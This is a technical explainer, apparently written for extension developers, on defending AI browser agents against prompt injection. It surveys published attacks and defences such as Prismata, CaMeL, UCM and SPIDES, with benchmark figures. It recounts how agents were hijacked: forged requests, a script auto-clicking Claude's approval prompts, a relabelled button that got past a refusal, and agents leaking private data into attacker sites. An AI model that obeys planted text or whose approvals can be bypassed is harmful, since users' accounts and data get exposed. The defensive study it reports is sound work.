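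- Edge had separate modes for thinking and acting. Weizman found a moment during the switch between them when he could insert an instruction, and then let the agent act on it. Microsoft fixed this in version 150.0.4078.48.
- Opera Neon and Claude in Chrome fell to variants of the same technique.

Weizman received $20,500 in rewards for the five faults. The faults in Chrome and Edge have entries in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities. By late September the other three had none, and the press accounts don't list patched versions for them. BragJack is a proof of concept, and Хакер reports no real attacks of this kind.

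Weizman calls the technique "prompt forcing". Clubic's *Des chercheurs ont réussi à détourner les fonctions IA de Chrome* explains that the attacker gives the agent a complete request rather than hiding an instruction in something the model may read. A filter that looks for planted instructions in page text may therefore never detect the request.

A flaw that Weizman published on 4 November extended the problem from the browser to the whole computer. Claude Dispatch lets people send tasks from a phone to Claude Desktop, an agent that can run commands on their computer. Weizman reports in *ThisBash Escape* that Dispatch also accepted tasks from an ordinary logged-in session on claude.ai. An extension that could run scripts on that site could therefore send tasks to the desktop agent as if it were the user.

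The attack needs such an extension and a user who has logged in to both claude.ai and Claude Desktop, with Dispatch turned on and the computer awake. In the test, four messages got Claude to install a software package that opened the calculator. Claude first questioned the unfamiliar package, but a reassuring follow-up written as if by the user overcame its doubts. Claude also asked for approval before acting, but its requests appeared in the web page that the extension controlled, and a script clicked "Allow" each time.

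The Hacker News' *Malicious Browser Extensions Could Use Claude Dispatch to Run Code* (2026) separates what Weizman demonstrated from what he claimed. He ran his test on one computer. He also describes, but hasn't demonstrated, an attack from a home browser on a work laptop that shares the same Claude account. He says that Claude Code Remote Control and Claude Cowork sessions allow the same attack, but his write-up includes no test of either.

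Forever Security reported the fault on 14 May. By its account, Anthropic accepted the report as valid five days later, closed it as a duplicate of an issue it had found internally, and said on 13 October that it would retire Dispatch, aiming for the end of that month. According to the Dispatch help page in early November, the feature was closed to new users, but some existing customers could keep using it for now. The page did not mention a retirement. The researchers said that week that the fault was still exploitable.

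### Authenticating the sender and the user's gesture

An extension with access to claude.ai is already a serious compromise, since it can read the user's conversations there and act on the site, but that doesn't justify giving it access to anything else. Through Claude, an extension that the user had allowed onto one website gained access to their Gmail in one case and their operating system in another. Because Claude supplied this additional access, its developers are responsible for deciding who may use it.

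The incidents suggest that an extension should authenticate the sender and the user's gesture as well as the origin. The origin identifies the site a message came from, but not which script on that site sent it or whether the user wanted anything done. In the clerk's extension, this rule would work as follows.

1. Free-text instructions come only from the side panel, and the background script checks the panel's exact address. No website may send them, including the vendor's own.
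2. If the vendor's site has to start something, it sends only the name of a task from a fixed list. The wording stays in the extension, and the list contains nothing that reads private accounts or creates tickets.
3. The extension ignores any click on the site for which `isTrusted` is false, and then asks the clerk to confirm the task in the side panel.
4. Each approval covers one action with its exact details and works once.
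5. The permission mode is a setting that only the clerk can change, in the extension's own pages. The extension doesn't read it from a message or a web address.

The third step needs both the `isTrusted` check and approval in the side panel. Manifold's researchers recommend the check, which takes one line and would have stopped the forged click they demonstrated. But it runs in the content script, so an attacker who controls the page's process can skip it. Even a genuine click doesn't prove that the user meant to approve the action, because a script that can rewrite the page can change the button's label. The side panel avoids both problems because neither the page nor another extension's content script can change what it displays. Dispatch also had an approval step, but showed it in a page that the attacker controlled.

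LayerX also recommends that the website sign its requests with a secret token. This would help only if other scripts on the page could not reach the token. A script running as part of claude.ai could probably read the token or call the page's signing function. LayerX's other proposal is for the extension to accept messages only from named extensions, not from websites. This is more robust, but the extension would lose features that start on the vendor's site.

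These checks require an extra click from the user whenever a task begins outside the panel. That seems reasonable, because most of the clerk's tasks begin with her typing in the panel and wouldn't need the extra click.

### What a sender check cannot stop

When the clerk types "summarise this page and file it", her instruction passes every test above. It comes from the right panel, she typed it herself, and she wants the ticket. The background script then fetches the supplier's page, as she asked, and this adds the page author's text to the model's context without the author having to forge anything.

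Lee and colleagues' sender check ensures that only trusted parts of the extension can submit a user's instruction. They state that the check does little against text in a page that the model reads along with the instruction, so they add a second model that reviews each action.

The problem affects products from large vendors as well as small extensions. Notebookcheck's *Claude, Gemini, Comet* reports that the research group Zenity Labs turned five AI browsers against their users at the Black Hat security conference in August 2026. The five were Claude in Chrome, Gemini in Chrome, Comet, ChatGPT Atlas and Copilot in Edge. The attacks needed only an e-mail, a calendar invitation or a link under a social media post, and the victim didn't have to click on it.

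A sender check can't filter out such content, because the user is entitled to have it read. The extension has to accept the page text and then limit what the model can do, starting with the model's permissions and tools.

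## Giving the extension fewer permissions and the model fewer tools

An attacker who plants an instruction can only use the tools the model has, and those tools can only use the permissions and logins the extension has. Removing some of them limits the damage even from attacks that nobody notices. But each removal also takes some functionality away from the user, and with an AI extension it's hard to know in advance what the user will need.

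### Browser permissions

The most important choice is between standing access to every site and access to one tab at a time. If the manifest contains `https://*/*`, the clerk's extension can read her bank's page in another tab while she works on a supplier's. According to Google, the alternative `activeTab` permission gives the extension access to the current tab when the user clicks its toolbar button, chooses its item in the right-click menu, presses its keyboard shortcut or accepts its suggestion in the address bar. Access continues across pages on the same site and ends when the user goes to a different site or closes the tab.

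While `activeTab` access lasts, the extension can do much of what standing access would allow on that site, including inserting scripts. But an attacker who takes over the extension has to wait for the user to invoke it, and then gets access to only one tab, whereas standing access would let them reach every site immediately.

`activeTab` should also make the storage attack from the previous section harder, because an extension that inserts its content script only after a click runs that script in far fewer pages.

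The drawback is that the clerk has to press the toolbar button on each supplier's page before she types, because typing into the side panel isn't on Google's list of gestures. Comparing prices in five tabs takes five clicks. An agent that opens new sites by itself can't work this way.

A reviewer who reads only the `host_permissions` entry can miss a lot of what an extension can access. According to Chrome for Developers, content scripts declared in the manifest need no host permission because they have their own list of matching sites. An extension with the `tabs` permission can also read the URLs of tabs without a host permission.

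For functions that few people use, the developer can declare optional permissions, which the extension requests while it is running. According to Mozilla, a Firefox extension can request them only in response to a user action such as a click, and users can later manage the permissions they granted. The drawback is an extra prompt in the middle of a task.

Optional permissions mainly protect people who never turn on the feature that needs them. An extension can give up a permission, but Chromium's *Extension Permissions* explains that Chrome still remembers the user's consent. The extension, or an attacker who controls its background script, can therefore regain the permission later without a new prompt.

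Some permissions give an extension access to more than web pages. Google's *Permissions* lists the warning that users see for each one. For `clipboardRead` it is "Read data you copy and paste", and that data may include a password copied from a password manager. An extension with `downloads` can manage downloaded files. With `nativeMessaging` it can exchange messages with a program installed on the computer, so what it can do also depends on which requests that program accepts. The clerk's extension needs none of these permissions if she copies summaries out of the panel by hand.

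The warnings are a poor guide to how powerful a permission is. Google lists none for `cookies` or `scripting`, but an extension with `cookies` and access to a site can read the cookies that keep the user logged in there.

Google's *Protect user privacy*, written for an older version of the manifest, advises developers to wait until the update that adds a feature before requesting the permissions it needs.

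### Tools for the model

A summariser needs no tools. The background script sends the page text to the model and shows the reply in the side panel as plain text. A planted instruction can still make the summary false, but it can't make the extension take any action. Forged instructions similarly achieved nothing harmful against WebPilot.

Vardanyan (2025), in *Building Browser Agents*, calls this an assistant agent and says it accounts for most of the safe use of browser agents today. He founded FillApp, which makes a browser agent, and bases his advice on a year of running it, not on attack tests. He describes two other types with more tools:

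- A research agent can open pages, click and type, though often only in search bars. Code restricts it to a list of approved domains and blocks clicks on anything labelled "send", "post" or "delete".
- A data-entry agent can fill in particular forms, usually in one tab, and often can't leave the site.

A domain allowlist stops the agent from visiting an attacker's site or sending data straight to it. However, Trail of Bits' testers still leaked data through DNS lookups and search terms, and an approved site may display text written by strangers. An allowlist also prevents the clerk from using a new supplier's site until someone adds it. It is therefore better suited to limiting where her extension can write than where it can read, because she reads many suppliers' sites but writes to only one ticket system.

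Blocking clicks by keyword is weaker, because it relies on labels that come from the page. LayerX got around one of Claude's refusals by relabelling a "Share" button, and an English word list won't recognise a German "Löschen" ("Delete") button. Keyword blocking is useful as an extra check but shouldn't be the only one.

Vardanyan also suggests removing parts of a page before the model reads it. For example, a recruiting agent on LinkedIn never receives the user's messages because code deletes the message pane from the agent's copy of the page. He calls this a guarantee, but it fails if the code no longer recognises the pane, which could happen after a site redesign.

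For agents that take actions, Mint Security's *Beware of the tiny agents in your browser* recommends narrow tools over general ones. If the model has a general `click` tool, an attacker can combine clicks to make a bank transfer that the developer never considered. A tool that only transfers money, and only after approval, can't be used for anything else. Trail of Bits similarly recommends one tool per service, such as a dedicated Gmail tool. The developer may then have to write dozens of tools, and the agent is less useful on any service that lacks a dedicated tool.

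The clerk's extension writes to only one service, so this is cheap. Its tool could look like this:

```js
const createTicket = {
  name: "create_ticket",
  parameters: {
    type: "object",
    properties: {
      category: {
        enum: ["quote", "delivery", "complaint", "reorder", "other"]
      },
      body: { type: "string", maxLength: 2000 }
    },
    required: ["category", "body"],
    additionalProperties: false
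  }
};
```

The model can choose one of five categories and write a body of up to 2,000 characters. The definition only describes the tool to the model, so the background script has to check every call against it. The ticket system's address is fixed in the code.

The contact address isn't a parameter either. The background script gets the tab's origin from the browser and uses it to look up the address in the company's own list of suppliers, so a stranger who writes an address into a supplier's page can't redirect the purchase request. However, the clerk has to enter the address herself for a new supplier or one that sells through a marketplace site.

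"reorder" stays on the list because filing reorder tickets is part of her job. A planted instruction could still cause an unwanted order, but the order would go to a known supplier.

The developer should also separate reading from writing. `create_ticket` returns only the new ticket's number, because returning the whole ticket, or similar ones, could bring colleagues' text into the model's context. Reading tickets requires a separate tool, which the model doesn't get for this task, so the clerk can't use the extension to check for duplicate tickets.

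Some agents do need a general `click` tool. Vardanyan's agent refers to page elements by number, and the number 10 might refer to the "Cancel" button when the model reads the page and the "Delete" button a moment later. Vardanyan therefore adds a version number to each reference, and the code rejects the click if the page has changed since the model read it.

### Logins and tokens

Trail of Bits recommends running the agent's tools in a separate browser instance, or a minimal sandboxed one, without the user's cookies, history or stored data. An agent that follows a planted instruction to open the user's webmail will then reach only a login page. It also can't log the user in to an attacker's account or fill their history with illegal sites.

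An agent in a separate browser is much less convenient because it can't use the accounts where the user has already logged in. Trail of Bits suggests asking the user to log in again there when a task requires it. This adds a step for the user, and the agent can access the account for as long as the login lasts.

An extension runs in the browser where the user is logged in, so full separation needs a second browser. A simpler option is to have the background script fetch pages without cookies. That works for public pages but not for a supplier's site that shows prices only to registered customers. Neither option protects the conversation itself, which Brave's researchers got Tabstack to send out.

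When a task does need an account, a short-lived token is safer than the user's full login. A token is a string that a program presents to prove it may do something. The ticket system could issue one that expires after ten minutes and only lets the extension create tickets. A thief who stole it could file tickets until it expired, but could not do everything else that the clerk's session cookie allows her to do there.

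The ticket system has to support tokens this narrow, and the extension has to keep renewing them. If it stores a long-lived secret to renew them, anyone who steals the secret can get new tokens too. An expiry time also doesn't prevent a harmful tool call while the token is valid.

### Why nobody writes the policy

Least privilege depends on knowing what a task requires. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines *T*(*q*) as the smallest set of actions that fulfils a user's request *q*. An agent exceeds its privileges whenever it takes an action outside *T*(*q*). The definition covers each action's details as well as its type, so an agent that creates a ticket with the wrong category exceeds its privileges even if the clerk asked for a ticket.

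*T*(*q*) is often unknown in advance, a difficulty Ji and colleagues acknowledge. Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025) compare agents with phone apps in *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing*. An app usually does a fixed set of things, so its developer can choose its permissions, and others can check the code to see whether it needs them. For an agent, the only basis for choosing permissions is the user's request, and the next request may be for something quite different.

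Their example is an agent told to "comment on GitLab issue 745 that we're done". It should be able to open that issue and write in its comment box, and do nothing else on GitLab or in the user's browser. If the user then asks for a summary of the same issue, the agent could clear its context and work out a new policy, which is secure but discards everything it has learned. If it keeps the context, it has to set its own new permissions while that context contains text that a stranger may have written. Chrome's Agent Origin Sets and information-flow rules, which the next section covers, address part of this problem.

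A user may want the agent to go beyond the literal request. If issue 745 depends on another issue, a good summary may have to cover both. The agent then chooses what to read next because of what a page mentions, which is also how a planted instruction works.

Even a correct policy is hard to enforce on an agent that operates web pages. Its action might be `click(101)`, which could buy a product, delete an account or post a comment, depending on the page. Christodorescu and colleagues consider clicks too low-level for a sensible policy. They point to ceLLMate, which checks the resulting web requests instead, because a request to post a comment looks different from one to delete an account. But ceLLMate works only on sites whose developers provide the information it needs.

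### Prismata: judging a button by its place in the page

In *Prismata*, Villa, Tan and colleagues (2026) try to derive the policy from the page automatically, without help from the site. To find out what a button does, a program has to read the text around it, some of which an attacker may have written. If a model read the whole page to set the agent's limits, a planted instruction could target that model instead of the agent.

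Their solution relies on the DOM, a tree of nested elements. Every button has a path from the root down through the elements that contain it. For a "Reset password" button, the path might run through the page body, the account menu and the security settings. Developers write most of these containers, so a model can usually tell what a button is for from its path alone. A malicious review elsewhere on the page isn't on that path, so it can't affect the decision.

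Prismata sits between the agent and the browser and processes each page as follows:

1. A model reads the user's task, and nothing from the page, and decides whose content the task requires. The choices are the site's developer, other users, hosted parties such as marketplace sellers, and outside parties such as advertisers.
2. For every button, link and field, another model reads the task and that element's path and decides whether the task needs the element. Villa and colleagues call this the action gate.
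3. A third check works down each path from the root and labels who wrote each element. The model doing this receives only the element and those above it. Code then locks the label before revealing the next element down.
4. Ordinary code removes content that the task doesn't require. If the agent should read something but not use it, the code leaves the text and removes the identifier the agent would need to click it.
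5. When the agent chooses an action, the code checks the target once more and rejects a forbidden action before the browser carries it out. The whole process repeats on the next version of the page.

The labelling step follows a 1977 integrity model by K. J. Biba, designed to keep less trusted data from influencing more trusted data. In Prismata, an element can never have a more trusted label than the element that contains it. If a section has the heading "Customer reviews", everything inside it counts as user content, so a review written to look like part of the site's own menu can't regain the site's privileges.

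Each element *e* therefore gets two permission levels, one from the action gate and one from the labelling, and the code applies the stricter one:

cap(*e*, task) = min(cap_gate(*e*, task), cap_Biba(*e*, task))

Planted text can influence both only if it lies on the path to the button the attacker wants clicked and nothing above it shows that an outsider wrote it. An example would be a "Message" button inside an element described only by a name that another user chose.

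Villa and colleagues measured how often this happens on 5,664 saved pages, using language models to mark the untrusted content. Of 90,408 paths to such content, 1,086 led on to something the agent could click or fill in. In 94 of those, or 0.10% of all paths, no warning sign came first. Links made up 79 of the 94, and the researchers consider them low-risk because following a link on a well-built site shouldn't change anything. Without the links, the figure drops to 0.017%.

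These percentages make the gap look smaller than it is. Most of the 90,408 paths lead to plain text with nothing to click, so an attacker has no use for them. Prismata misses 8.7% of the 1,086 that matter, and an attacker can look for a site that has one of the missed paths. Links can be harmful too, since opening Trail of Bits' "magic link" logged the user in to an attacker's account.

### What Prismata achieved in tests

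The researchers tested Prismata in WebArena, which contains working copies of sites such as a shop, a forum and GitLab. The agent used OpenAI's gpt-5.4-mini. The attacks were three pop-ups resembling advertisements. One contained an offer of a shortcut, another a claim that the task was already complete, and the third an instruction to ignore earlier instructions. An attack counted as successful if the agent interacted with the planted content.

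| Test | Attack success without Prismata | Attack success with it | Task success without Prismata | Task success with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut | 63.9% | 2.1% | 11.2% | 24.4% |
| False completion | 92.5% | 0.0% | 2.3% | 24.8% |
| Ignore instructions | 100.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 19.9% |
| Average of the three | 85.5% | 0.7% | 4.5% | 23.0% |
| No attack | – | – | 29.9% | 26.6% |

The drop from 85.5% to 0.7% is large, and adaptive versions of the attacks also failed in a smaller test. But pop-up advertisements are probably among the easiest attacks for Prismata to stop, because few tasks need advertising and the code can remove all of it. In a separate benchmark, WASP, one of the attacks succeeded once in 21 attempts without Prismata and never with it, but that difference is too small to conclude much from.

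On ordinary tasks, the agent's completion rate fell from 29.9% to 26.6%, a loss of about one in nine of the tasks it would otherwise have completed. We can't tell from this how much a more capable agent would lose. On a set of 20 tasks, the estimated model cost rose from $1.11 to $1.62, even with heavy reuse of earlier labels. The time spent on model requests was about two and a half times as long.

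The labels were fairly accurate. One expert labelled 20 pages by hand, taking about an hour for each, and would have allowed at least 93% of the elements that each of six models let through. But Villa and colleagues point out that averages like this can hide the one wrong label an attacker needs.

Prismata doesn't try to prevent harm that stays within the task. If a user asks for the best-reviewed bow tie, the agent has to read the reviews, and a false one can sway the purchase. Prismata also doesn't cover instructions hidden in images, and it gives little protection when a task requires the agent to act on strangers' content.

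Prismata's assumption that the site itself is honest matters more for the clerk. Prismata could limit the harm from a malicious customer review on a supplier's page, but it would treat text by a malicious supplier as the developer's own. It also controls only actions on page elements, so an extension that gives the model a general `fetch` tool would need a separate check for that tool.

### The clerk's extension before and after

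The clerk's extension doesn't need anything like Prismata, because the model's only tool is `create_ticket` and it has no buttons to choose between. A first version built to handle any request might have had everything in the "Before" column below.

| | Before | After | Cost to the clerk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier pages | `https://*/*`, at all times | `activeTab` and `scripting`, after a click | A click in each tab |
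| Ticket system | Covered by `https://*/*` | Host permission for `https://tickets.example.com/*` | An update if the system moves |
| Other tabs | `tabs` | Removed | No questions about all her open tabs |
| Automating any site | `debugger` | Removed | She fills in suppliers' forms herself |
| Login cookies | `cookies` | Removed | None |
| Clipboard | `clipboardRead`, `clipboardWrite` | Removed | She copies summaries by hand |
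| Saving files | `downloads` | Optional | A prompt the first time she saves a summary |
| Programs on her computer | `nativeMessaging` | Removed | No direct link to her spreadsheet program |
| Panel and settings | `sidePanel`, `storage` | Unchanged | None |
| Model's tools for a summary | Click, type, open any address, fetch | None | The model can't look anything up on other pages |
| Model's tools for filing | The same four | `create_ticket`, with a category and a body | She enters the contact address for unlisted suppliers |
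| Access to the ticket system | Her full login | A ten-minute token that can only create tickets, if the system offers one | She may have to log in again occasionally |

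## Deciding which tool calls may run once the model has read untrusted text

With its permissions trimmed, the clerk's extension has only one tool left that changes anything, `create_ticket`. She types "summarise this page and file it", the background script adds the supplier's page to the model's context, and the model responds with a call to that tool. The enforcement code has to run the call, block it or ask the clerk. The call doesn't show whether her request or a review planted on the page led to it. But the enforcement code can check what text the model had been given, because the background script supplied it.

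Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) argue in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* that once an agent has taken in untrusted input, it must be impossible for that input to trigger a consequential action. They doubt that general-purpose agents can meet this standard with current language models, so they propose designs that restrict what the agent can do.

The more precisely the code tracks where text came from, the fewer tool calls it has to block. If it records only which sites the model has read, it must treat each site as a single source. With a label for every paragraph, it can allow more calls, but someone has to supply the labels.

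### Counting the origins in the context

Trail of Bits proposes a rule that needs neither labels nor a second model. The code keeps a list of origins for each chat session and adds the origin of every page or attachment that a tool loads, counting each file as an origin of its own. Before a tool sends a request, the code checks the list:

- If the list is empty, the tool may send any request.
- If the list has one origin, the tool may send requests to that origin only.
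- If the list has several, the tool may send none, because the code can't determine which origin influenced the model's output.

A web search returns text from many sites, and the search terms can leak private data. Trail of Bits therefore counts a search as several origins and allows it only while the list is empty. Taken literally, this means an agent can search but can't then open any of the results.

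The rule would have stopped the cross-site leak that Trail of Bits demonstrated, because an agent that had read the attacker's page could not then have opened the private one. It would also block the clerk's ticket, whether harmless or harmful, because the list contains only the supplier's origin and the ticket system has a different one. But if the extension had a tool for placing orders, the rule would not stop instructions planted in a review from making the extension order goods on the supplier's own site under the clerk's login.

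The rule is therefore reasonable for an extension that works on one public site at a time, but it is a poor fit for the clerk's extension, which exists to carry information between sites.

### Separating the sites an agent reads from those it changes

Google's design for Chrome bases an agent's permissions on the user's task instead of on what the agent has read. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes Agent Origin Sets, two lists of sites that Chrome keeps for each session of its built-in Gemini agent. The agent may read content from read-only origins, and may also click and type on read-writable ones. Chrome withholds content from all other origins, so an advertisement in a frame from an unrelated site never reaches the model.

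The planning model can propose new origins, but a separate gating function that doesn't see untrusted web content decides whether they are relevant. If the model writes an address itself, ordinary code also checks that it is a known public one. This should block the made-up subdomains that Trail of Bits used to leak data through DNS.

Under this design, the ticket could go ahead. The gating function would presumably make the supplier's site readable and the ticket system writable, since the clerk's task involves both. The sets only limit where the agent can act, so once the ticket system is writable, the agent can file a "reorder" ticket as easily as any other.

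Chrome launched with a simpler version that tracked only the read-writable set, so the agent could presumably also act on any site it was allowed to read. Parker gives no attack success rates for either version. Google offers up to $20,000 to researchers who demonstrate a breach. Chrome also has a critic model and asks for user approval, which the next section covers.

The sets belong to Chrome's own agent, so an extension developer would have to keep similar lists in the background script. That's easy for the clerk's extension, because it writes to only one site.

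### Following text from one site to another

An agent that reads several sites may mix their text, so the code must track which sites each sentence came from. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers*, first measured how often agents carry private data across sites. In their benchmark, SOPBench, the agent handles private information on one site, such as an airline's, and then works on a second site where an attacker has planted a request for that information. The researchers counted a leak only if the agent wrote exactly the requested data into the second site.

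With BrowserOS and the GPT-5.4 model, hand-written planted text succeeded in 3% to 42% of runs when the second site imitated Reddit, depending on the kind of private data, and in 81% to 100% when it imitated Google Forms. Comet and ChatGPT Atlas also leaked data, but the researchers ran each combination of sites only three times on those products.

BrowserOS also leaked data without any attacker. Wang and colleagues embedded a private page in a frame on another site, then asked the agent to summarise everything it saw and write the summary into a text box. The agent put the private data in the box every time. When it visited the same kinds of pages one after the other, with no planted text, it leaked nothing.

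Their remedy, SOPGuard, stores each piece of text that the agent reads along with its origin. When the model produces new text, such as a summary, SOPGuard works out which stored pieces *d*₁ to *d*ₙ it drew on and gives it all their origins:

origins(summary) = origins(*d*₁) ∪ … ∪ origins(*d*ₙ)

Before the agent types text into a site, SOPGuard compares the text's origins with the site's own. If any differ, it pauses and shows the user a pop-up that names the sites, with buttons to approve or deny.

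On SOPBench, this reduced leaks to zero. It added 2.07% to 5.79% to the running time and had no measurable effect on how many tasks the agent completed. But SOPGuard relies on the agent's own model to identify which pieces a summary drew on, so the labels are only as reliable as the model. The stronger models did this accurately in tests with up to ten origins. The planted texts in SOPBench contained requests for data, however, and a text written to target SOPGuard might also cause the model to omit an origin.

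The code could avoid relying on the model by labeling every new text with the origins of everything in the history. Wang and colleagues rejected this because it would give the user far too many false warnings.

### Keeping untrusted text away from the model that holds the tools

An attacker has much less influence if the model that chooses the tool calls never reads the untrusted text. The programmer Simon Willison proposed this dual-model pattern in 2023. As Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe it, a privileged model receives the user's instruction and can call tools, while a quarantined model reads untrusted text and has no tools. The quarantined model's answer is stored in a named variable. The privileged model receives only the variable's name, which it can put in a tool call, and ordinary code then fills in the value.

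For the clerk's request, the privileged model could write this short program:

```python
page = read_tab()
summary = quarantined_model("Summarise this page", page)
create_ticket(category="other", body=summary)
```

The first line fetches the supplier's page, the second has the quarantined model summarise it, and the third files the summary. The privileged model writes all three lines before any model has read the page, so an instruction planted in the page can't add a fourth line.

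CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, runs programs of this kind. *CaMeLoT*, a 2026 paper that builds on it, explains that CaMeL's interpreter tags every value with its sources and with who may read it. At each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, a small function that checks these tags. The clerk's developer could write a policy that refuses the category "reorder" unless that value came only from the clerk.

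A planted review can still change what the summary says. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues acknowledge the same limit in their example of a program that e-mails the day's schedule to the user's boss. The interpreter's restricted version of Python may also be a weak point. According to *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025), it keeps features that make it hard to prove where information can flow, and a language designed for security would be better.

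The program above also files everything under "other", which avoids a difficult decision. The clerk didn't name a category, and the privileged model can't choose one based on a page it hasn't read. If the privileged model lets the quarantined model choose among the five categories, whoever wrote the page can control the choice.

An agent that operates websites has a further problem, because it has to see a page to find the buttons. *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* (Nikolić, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) solves this by hiding only part of the page. Its system, UCM, leaves the site's own menus and product descriptions visible and replaces anything the site's owner can't vouch for with a placeholder, such as "user comment".

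The agent can ask a quarantined model about the hidden text, but the answer must be true or false, a number, a date or a choice from a fixed list. In the extended version that was tested, the agent could also get free text if the user approved it first.

Such short answers can't carry instructions, and none of the attacks in the researchers' own tests succeeded. But the answers can be wrong. Someone who writes a GitLab issue might get the quarantined model to falsely report it as critical or as the one the user was looking for, and the agent would then act on the wrong issue. Nikolić and colleagues list this as a known limitation and suggest adding policies for individual actions. The clerk's ticket category has this weakness because it is chosen from a fixed list.

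### How SPIDES labels a page

*SPIDES* (Zverev, Kim and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that tracks such answers after the agent has read them. It uses information-flow control, meaning that code labels data and checks the labels whenever the data moves. Zverev was also a joint first author of the UCM paper.

Every page element has two labels. The integrity label is Trusted if the site's operator can vouch for the content, and Untrusted otherwise. The reader label is the set *R* of those who may see the content, which can include the user and any number of web origins. For public content, *R* includes everyone.

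The user keeps a list of trusted origins, which has to include every site where they have an account. Operators of those sites write the labels into the HTML as two attributes, `data-ifc-integrity` and `data-ifc-readers`. An element without a label inherits the label of its nearest labelled ancestor. If there is none, SPIDES treats the element as Trusted and Public. On sites outside the list, it ignores these attributes and treats everything as Untrusted and Public.

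The model's context has the same two labels. It starts as Trusted, with a reader set *C* that includes everyone. SPIDES replaces an element with a variable if showing it would make the context's labels stricter:

hide if (the context is Trusted and the element is Untrusted) or *C* ⊈ *R*

The condition *C* ⊈ *R* means that someone who may read the context isn't allowed to read the element. Suppose the supplier's site is on the clerk's trusted list and its operator has labelled the page. The model would start with this view:

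| Element | Integrity | Readers | What the model sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product name and price | Trusted | Everyone | The text |
| Customer review | Untrusted | Everyone | `[var_1]` |
| The clerk's agreed discount | Trusted | The clerk and the supplier's site | `[var_2]` |

The model can put a variable in a tool call without reading its value, or pass the variable to a quarantined model, whose output becomes another variable. If the task requires the value itself, the model can call `inspect_variable`, but the context then takes on the element's restrictions. If the model reads the review, the context becomes Untrusted. If it reads the discount, *C* shrinks to *C* ∩ *R*, which leaves only the clerk and the supplier's site. The context's labels can only get stricter as the task goes on.

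### What SPIDES lets the agent do

SPIDES uses two conditions to decide whether a browser action may run without asking the user:

- **Trusted action:** neither the context nor anything in the call is Untrusted.
- **Permitted flow:** the site that receives the data is in *C* and in the reader set of every variable in the call.

The condition depends on what the action could do and where:

| Browser action | When it runs without asking |
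|---|---|
| Reading the page, listing tabs, viewing past network requests | Always |
| Filling in a form without submitting it, on any site | Trusted action or permitted flow |
| Clicking, submitting, pressing a key or opening an address, on a site outside the trusted list | Trusted action or permitted flow |
| The same actions on a trusted site | Trusted action |
| Running arbitrary code in the page | Never, because SPIDES blocks it |

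If an action fails its condition, SPIDES asks the user to approve it.

Trusted sites have the stricter rule because SPIDES assumes that the user has accounts only there. A click on a trusted site might spend money or delete something, while a click elsewhere can at most send data.

Where either condition is enough, an agent that nothing untrusted has influenced may send private data to any site, on the reasoning that no attacker can have chosen the destination. But this doesn't protect users from the model's own mistakes. If an embedded page's private text were labeled Trusted, SPIDES could allow the kind of accidental leak that BrowserOS produced in SOPBench.

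### How SPIDES performed on MicroNet

To test SPIDES, the researchers built MicroNet, a closed set of 28 linked websites with 470 pages and every element labelled. It includes 56 ordinary tasks, 22 of which require the agent to carry data between sites. Half of the 56 attacks are meant to trigger an unauthorised action and half to cause a leak. The attacker's text appears on the attacker's own site, in a user's post on a trusted site or in a third-party frame.

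The tests assumed a worst-case attacker. Whenever a planted instruction reached the main model, the test program replaced the model's response with tool calls the attacker would have chosen, so a model's own ability to resist did not count towards the defence's results. The researchers ran the benchmark five times with each of five models, two from OpenAI (the Sol and Terra versions of GPT-5.6) and three from Anthropic (Claude Sonnet 5, Opus 5 and Opus 5.5).

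| Defence | Attack success rate | Task success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5–95.7% | 58.2–91.1% |
| SOPGuard | 53.2–73.2% | 58.2–93.2% |
| UCM | 4.6–6.8% | 42.9–67.5% |
| SPIDES | 0% | 67.1–86.1% |

Each range spans the five models' averages. The figures without a defence and the task success rates for SOPGuard and UCM are weighted averages calculated from the breakdown that Zverev and colleagues published.

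UCM stopped all 50 attacks that used planted instructions. Its failures were all among the other six attacks, which planted false data that the agent needed for a decision. UCM lets the agent act on a short answer about hidden text without recording that the answer is untrusted. SPIDES records this in the context's label and asks the user before the agent acts on the answer.

The 0% for SPIDES follows from its design as long as the labels are correct, which they were in MicroNet. The researchers also assumed an ideal user who can tell safe requests from unsafe ones. The result therefore shows that the code enforces its rule correctly, but not how SPIDES would perform with wrong labels or a careless user. The worst-case assumption also didn't fully cover the six false-data attacks, because the researchers used the models' real responses for those.

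UCM+, an extended version of UCM, also blocked every attack. It keeps free-text answers in hidden variables, as SPIDES does, but its agent can never inspect them. SPIDES was no more secure than UCM+ in this test, but it completed more tasks with every model.

SPIDES also completed more tasks than the undefended agent with two of the models. This was partly because the model provider's safety filters sometimes blocked login details or phishing messages, which SPIDES hid from the main model. With GPT-5.6 Sol, however, SPIDES lowered the task success rate from about 91% to 86%.

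SPIDES required an average of 1.84 approvals per completed task, compared with 0.22 for SOPGuard. The estimated model cost was $0.37 to $1.42 per task, roughly double the cost without a defence.

### Whether agents need a same-origin policy

Zverev and colleagues argue that restoring the same-origin policy for agents is neither sufficient nor necessary to protect users.

Wang and colleagues designed SOPGuard only to stop data from crossing between sites, and there is good evidence that this isn't sufficient. In one MicroNet attack, a direct message on a social network contained an instruction to copy the user's private recovery e-mail address into their public profile. The address never left the site, so SOPGuard didn't ask for approval, and the attack succeeded in all 25 runs. Trail of Bits' Instagram test exposed the same weakness in real products. This weakness also explains much of SOPGuard's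 poor result, since 26 of the 56 attacks stay on one site and half try to trigger actions rather than leak data.

SPIDES blocked the profile attack in all 25 runs, but only at the last step. Its reader labels cover whole origins, so they don't distinguish a private settings page from a public profile on the same site. SPIDES therefore allowed the agent to type the address into the profile. It stopped the click on "Save changes" because the planted message had made the context Untrusted. On a site that saves text automatically, the address could have become public before that click.

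The claim that a same-origin policy isn't necessary holds in a narrower sense. In one task, the agent checks a discount by looking up a product from a deals site on a shopping search engine, which means carrying the product's name harmlessly from one site to the other. SOPGuard asked for approval in all 25 runs, while SPIDES asked in only four, and never just because the data crossed between sites.

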